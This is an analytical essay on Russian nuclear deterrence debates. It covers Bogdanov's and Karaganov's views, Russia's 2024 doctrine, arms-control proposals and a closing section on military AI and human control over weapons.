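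His account of the fighting follows the Russian government's. For example, he presents the attacks on Ukrainian power stations in spring 2024 as retaliation for Ukrainian drone strikes and border raids, although Russia had been bombing the power grid since October 2022.

His other case is the exchange of strikes between Israel and Iran in April and October 2024. Israel used aircraft armed with precision missiles, while Iran used long-range drones and medium-range ballistic missiles. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Israel was unlikely to mistake the attack for a nuclear one. The case is better evidence that a nuclear arsenal doesn't prevent large conventional attacks. Iran launched another such attack in June 2025, firing hundreds of missiles at Israel in response to Israeli air strikes.

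A stronger example came on 1 June 2025, two months after the English essay, when Ukraine launched drones from trucks hidden inside Russia and destroyed or damaged bombers that belonged to Russia's nuclear forces. Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt the country's ability to retaliate. But Moscow responded with conventional strikes, probably because most of its nuclear weapons are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones hadn't hit.

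Bogdanov's colleague Dmitry Stefanovich sees more benefit in conventional weapons. He writes in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025) that non-nuclear hypersonic missiles can delay the use of nuclear weapons in a war, presumably because they give a government a forceful option to try first. The Oreshnik launch fits his view quite well. Bogdanov's worry would matter more in a direct war between nuclear powers, when many missiles would be in the air and nobody would be sending warnings.

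### Russia's 2024 doctrine

Russia published its revised nuclear deterrence policy on 19 November 2024, the day of the ATACMS strike. Bogdanov thinks the main new element is the treatment of Belarus, which the document places under Russian nuclear protection. In an emergency Russia would also give Belarus warheads for joint use. Moscow had long said that NATO's similar arrangements violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but according to Bogdanov it dropped this objection in 2023.

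The document also lists dangers that might lead to a nuclear response, though not automatically. Bogdanov traces many of them to the war. He connects the clause on cutting off part of Russia's territory with talk in Eastern Europe of blockading Kaliningrad, the Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. He reads the clause on the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a reference to Ukraine acquiring nuclear or radiological weapons. He thinks the mention of ballistic missile, aircraft and drone launches is a direct response to the fighting.

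To judge whether the threshold has fallen, he compares what successive documents say about conventional attacks:

| Year | When Russia might respond with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 2000 | In situations critical for national security |
| 2010 | If the attack endangers the existence of the state |
| 2024 | If the attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |

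Bogdanov says the 2024 wording of Russia's nuclear doctrine clearly lowers the threshold for nuclear use, but that the threshold is still higher than it was in 2000. He calls the new text "much more vegetarian" than the 2000 one, even though Russia in 2000 faced neither a large war against a Western-backed enemy nor sweeping sanctions.

He is right that a "critical situation" could mean almost anything. But the wording is a poor guide to what a president would do. When the 2024 document came out, Ukrainian troops had held part of the Kursk region for three months. Moscow could have called that a critical threat to its territorial integrity, but it didn't use nuclear weapons.

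Bogdanov is no less critical of American doctrine, which reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" in defence of "vital interests". He thinks vague wording like this and long lists of conditions both suggest that a government doubts its weapons will restrain the enemy. A government may also list conditions to prevent misunderstanding, but he doesn't consider that.

### Why stable deterrence can encourage confrontation

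Bogdanov calls strategic stability between Russia and the United States "unshakable". He believes that without nuclear weapons, Russia and NATO would already be fighting a large war, because lesser tensions led to both world wars. Nobody can test that claim, but fear of nuclear war clearly made Western governments more cautious about which weapons they gave Ukraine and when.

He had sounded less alarmed before the invasion. In *A Hybrid Matryoshka and a Monastery* (2021), he wrote that the chance of a large-scale world war had fallen almost to zero.

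In the 2025 essay he warns that stability can make governments overconfident. This is his version of the stability–instability paradox, which he calls a "cruel joke" on those who rely on strategic stability. If each side expects fear of nuclear war to restrain the other, each will feel safe taking another step, such as supplying a longer-range missile or firing a new one in reply. When nothing terrible happens, the next step looks safe too. But nobody knows where the limit is, and Bogdanov thinks better conventional weapons and constant changes to doctrine are blurring it further.

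His essay *Сдерживание в эпоху малых форм* ("Deterrence in the Era of Small Forms", 2023) helps explain why such steps are hard to deter. According to the abstract, Cold War deterrence centred on the fear of a "convulsive" slide into total nuclear war. That fear has given way to confusion over the number of factors involved, and the main problem now is that the forms are small and varied.

A threat to destroy an enemy's cities is believable as a response to an all-out nuclear attack, but much less so as a response to a drone raid, a cyberattack or a single demonstration strike. A government could prepare smaller responses, but it would need many of them, and the enemy might misread any of them. Stefanovich cites the essay when he points out that preventing a nuclear first strike doesn't prevent fighting below that level.

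### Karaganov's case for stronger nuclear threats

By contrast, Sergei Karaganov, a foreign policy specialist at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, argued in June 2023 that Russia should lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons. He said it might have to strike targets in several European countries to make the West back down over Ukraine.

In the 2025 essay, Bogdanov rejects demands for the immediate use of tactical nuclear weapons against Ukraine or NATO, without saying who made these demands. He finds the frustration behind them understandable, but says nuclear weapons can't guarantee all of a country's interests and are "only a guarantee against others' Bombs".

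An older article by Karaganov explains why he expects more from them. MEMRI's *Renowned Russian Academic Karaganov* (2023) gives the text in English. MEMRI, an American institute that translates foreign media, dates the article to 2023, but it refers to Donald Trump as president-elect and was almost certainly written around the start of 2017. Karaganov lists eight kinds of deterrence, and two go well beyond preventing a nuclear attack:

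- Nuclear weapons make any major conflict that could draw in nuclear powers unacceptable, because it might grow into a global catastrophe.
- They make superiority in conventional weapons pointless or ruinously expensive. Russia can therefore make up for its neighbours' greater wealth by relying more on nuclear weapons, including shorter-range ones.

Bogdanov and Karaganov agree that nuclear weapons have prevented a major war, but the war in Ukraine has weakened Karaganov's larger claims. He had found it hard to imagine the United States and NATO giving Ukraine direct military support, because they knew how harshly Russia would respond, yet by 2024 American missiles were landing in the Bryansk region.

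Bogdanov argues that nuclear weapons could never have prevented that kind of help, while Karaganov thinks Russia's threats weren't frightening enough to prevent it. Karaganov pursued the idea with Dmitri Trenin and Sergei Avakyants, a former commander of Russia's Pacific Fleet. *From Restraining to Deterring* (Trenin, Avakyants and Karaganov, 2024) is the public version of a report meant to help update Russian deterrence policy. IMEMO's website also lists a 2024 article by Trenin on nuclear intimidation as a way to preserve peace, so the disagreement extends to Bogdanov's own institute.

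Karaganov's proposal could work only if the United States held back after Russia used nuclear weapons against a US ally. In the older article he says he is convinced that Washington would never have put its own territory at risk for its allies, and calls its promise to do so a bluff. Bogdanov replies in general terms that a strategy leading to a destructive retaliatory strike can't achieve a war's political goals. Russia would have to use nuclear weapons to find out whether Karaganov is right about American restraint, which seems a good enough reason to reject his proposal.

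Karaganov himself had also made a strong argument against limited nuclear use. In 2017 he warned that if a limited strike killed tens of thousands of people but led to no wider catastrophe, it could "destroy the entire mythology of nuclear deterrence". Other governments might then fear nuclear weapons less. He was thinking mainly of India and Pakistan or North Korea, but the same would apply to a Russian strike in Europe.

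### Rules for new weapons

Bogdanov would instead keep negotiating, even when a full treaty is out of reach. In the 2021 essay he compares his preferred mix of binding and voluntary agreements to a matryoshka, a set of nested Russian dolls. Binding treaties are at the centre, and the voluntary agreements around them deal with weapons that no treaty covers well. He names cyber weapons, space-based weapons, shorter-range nuclear weapons and long-range precision weapons.

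Bogdanov suggests a separate agreement on missile defence, under which Russia and the United States could share their development plans and show each other interception tests. They would also ban certain future systems, such as space-based interceptors, for 10 to 15 years. To prevent an arms race in space, he suggests combining a binding ban on particular weapons with a voluntary code of conduct. Governments disagree about which approach to take, and this would let them pursue both.

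The monastery in the title stands for the habit of strategic dialogue. Early medieval monasteries preserved knowledge until Europe could use it again, and Bogdanov wants diplomats to do the same with what Soviet and American negotiators learned about each other's fears. He recalls a joke that the two delegations knew each other's arguments well enough to swap places.

Bogdanov warned that looser arrangements could not replace the binding treaty at the centre of his plan. That treaty was New START, which has since expired. Dialogue could still prepare the way for a new treaty, but by his reasoning it would not be enough.

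### Artificial intelligence

Bogdanov does not mention artificial intelligence among the technologies he names in 2021. There is no known article or talk by him in Russian or English on military AI, combat robots or autonomous weapons, though his press columns may mention them. In the 2025 essay he discusses drones as long-range weapons but does not address whether they could select their own targets.

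Stefanovich, rather than Bogdanov, has taken up the subject of AI. The programme for a Red Cross round table, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists Stefanovich as a speaker on AI and strategic weapons, and doesn't list Bogdanov. The two men have written together about missiles, but Stefanovich's views on AI are not evidence of Bogdanov's.

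In his 2025 article, Stefanovich divides military AI into systems on board weapons and systems that help people make decisions, and notes that drone swarms may combine the two. He expects AI to matter most in logistics at first. He also thinks it will help analysts interpret data from satellites and early-warning radars, and that autonomous weapons could reduce casualties. His main ethical concern is that such weapons blur human responsibility for killing. He considers a ban on all autonomy in weapons unrealistic, since air defences and anti-ship missiles already have some. He would prefer governments to explain how decisions pass between the operator and the weapon.

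He is less convincing on nuclear weapons. He describes American calls for "meaningful human control" as rather cynical, because the United States also wants to use AI in its nuclear command systems. But a government can use AI to process warning data and still leave the launch decision to a person. Russia also has similar plans. In an earlier article for RIAC, Stefanovich himself wrote that Russia was using AI, or planning to use it, for missile warning and to make its control of nuclear weapons more resilient.

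Bogdanov is more convincing on what human control means in practice. He cites Lavender, a system Israel used to designate targets in Gaza, as an example of people approving a machine's suggestions. If an officer has only seconds to check a recommendation, or cannot check it at all, human approval may add little. The same could happen with a missile warning, when a president might have only minutes to decide.

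One of his practical proposals is a shared glossary, so that specialists from different countries mean the same thing by "artificial intelligence". The European Leadership Network, a security policy group, also recommends one in its survey of Russian writing on AI and nuclear weapons. The survey found that the lack of a common language complicates discussion even within countries. In Russia, military authors write mainly about the technology and international relations scholars about diplomacy, and the two groups only occasionally overlap.
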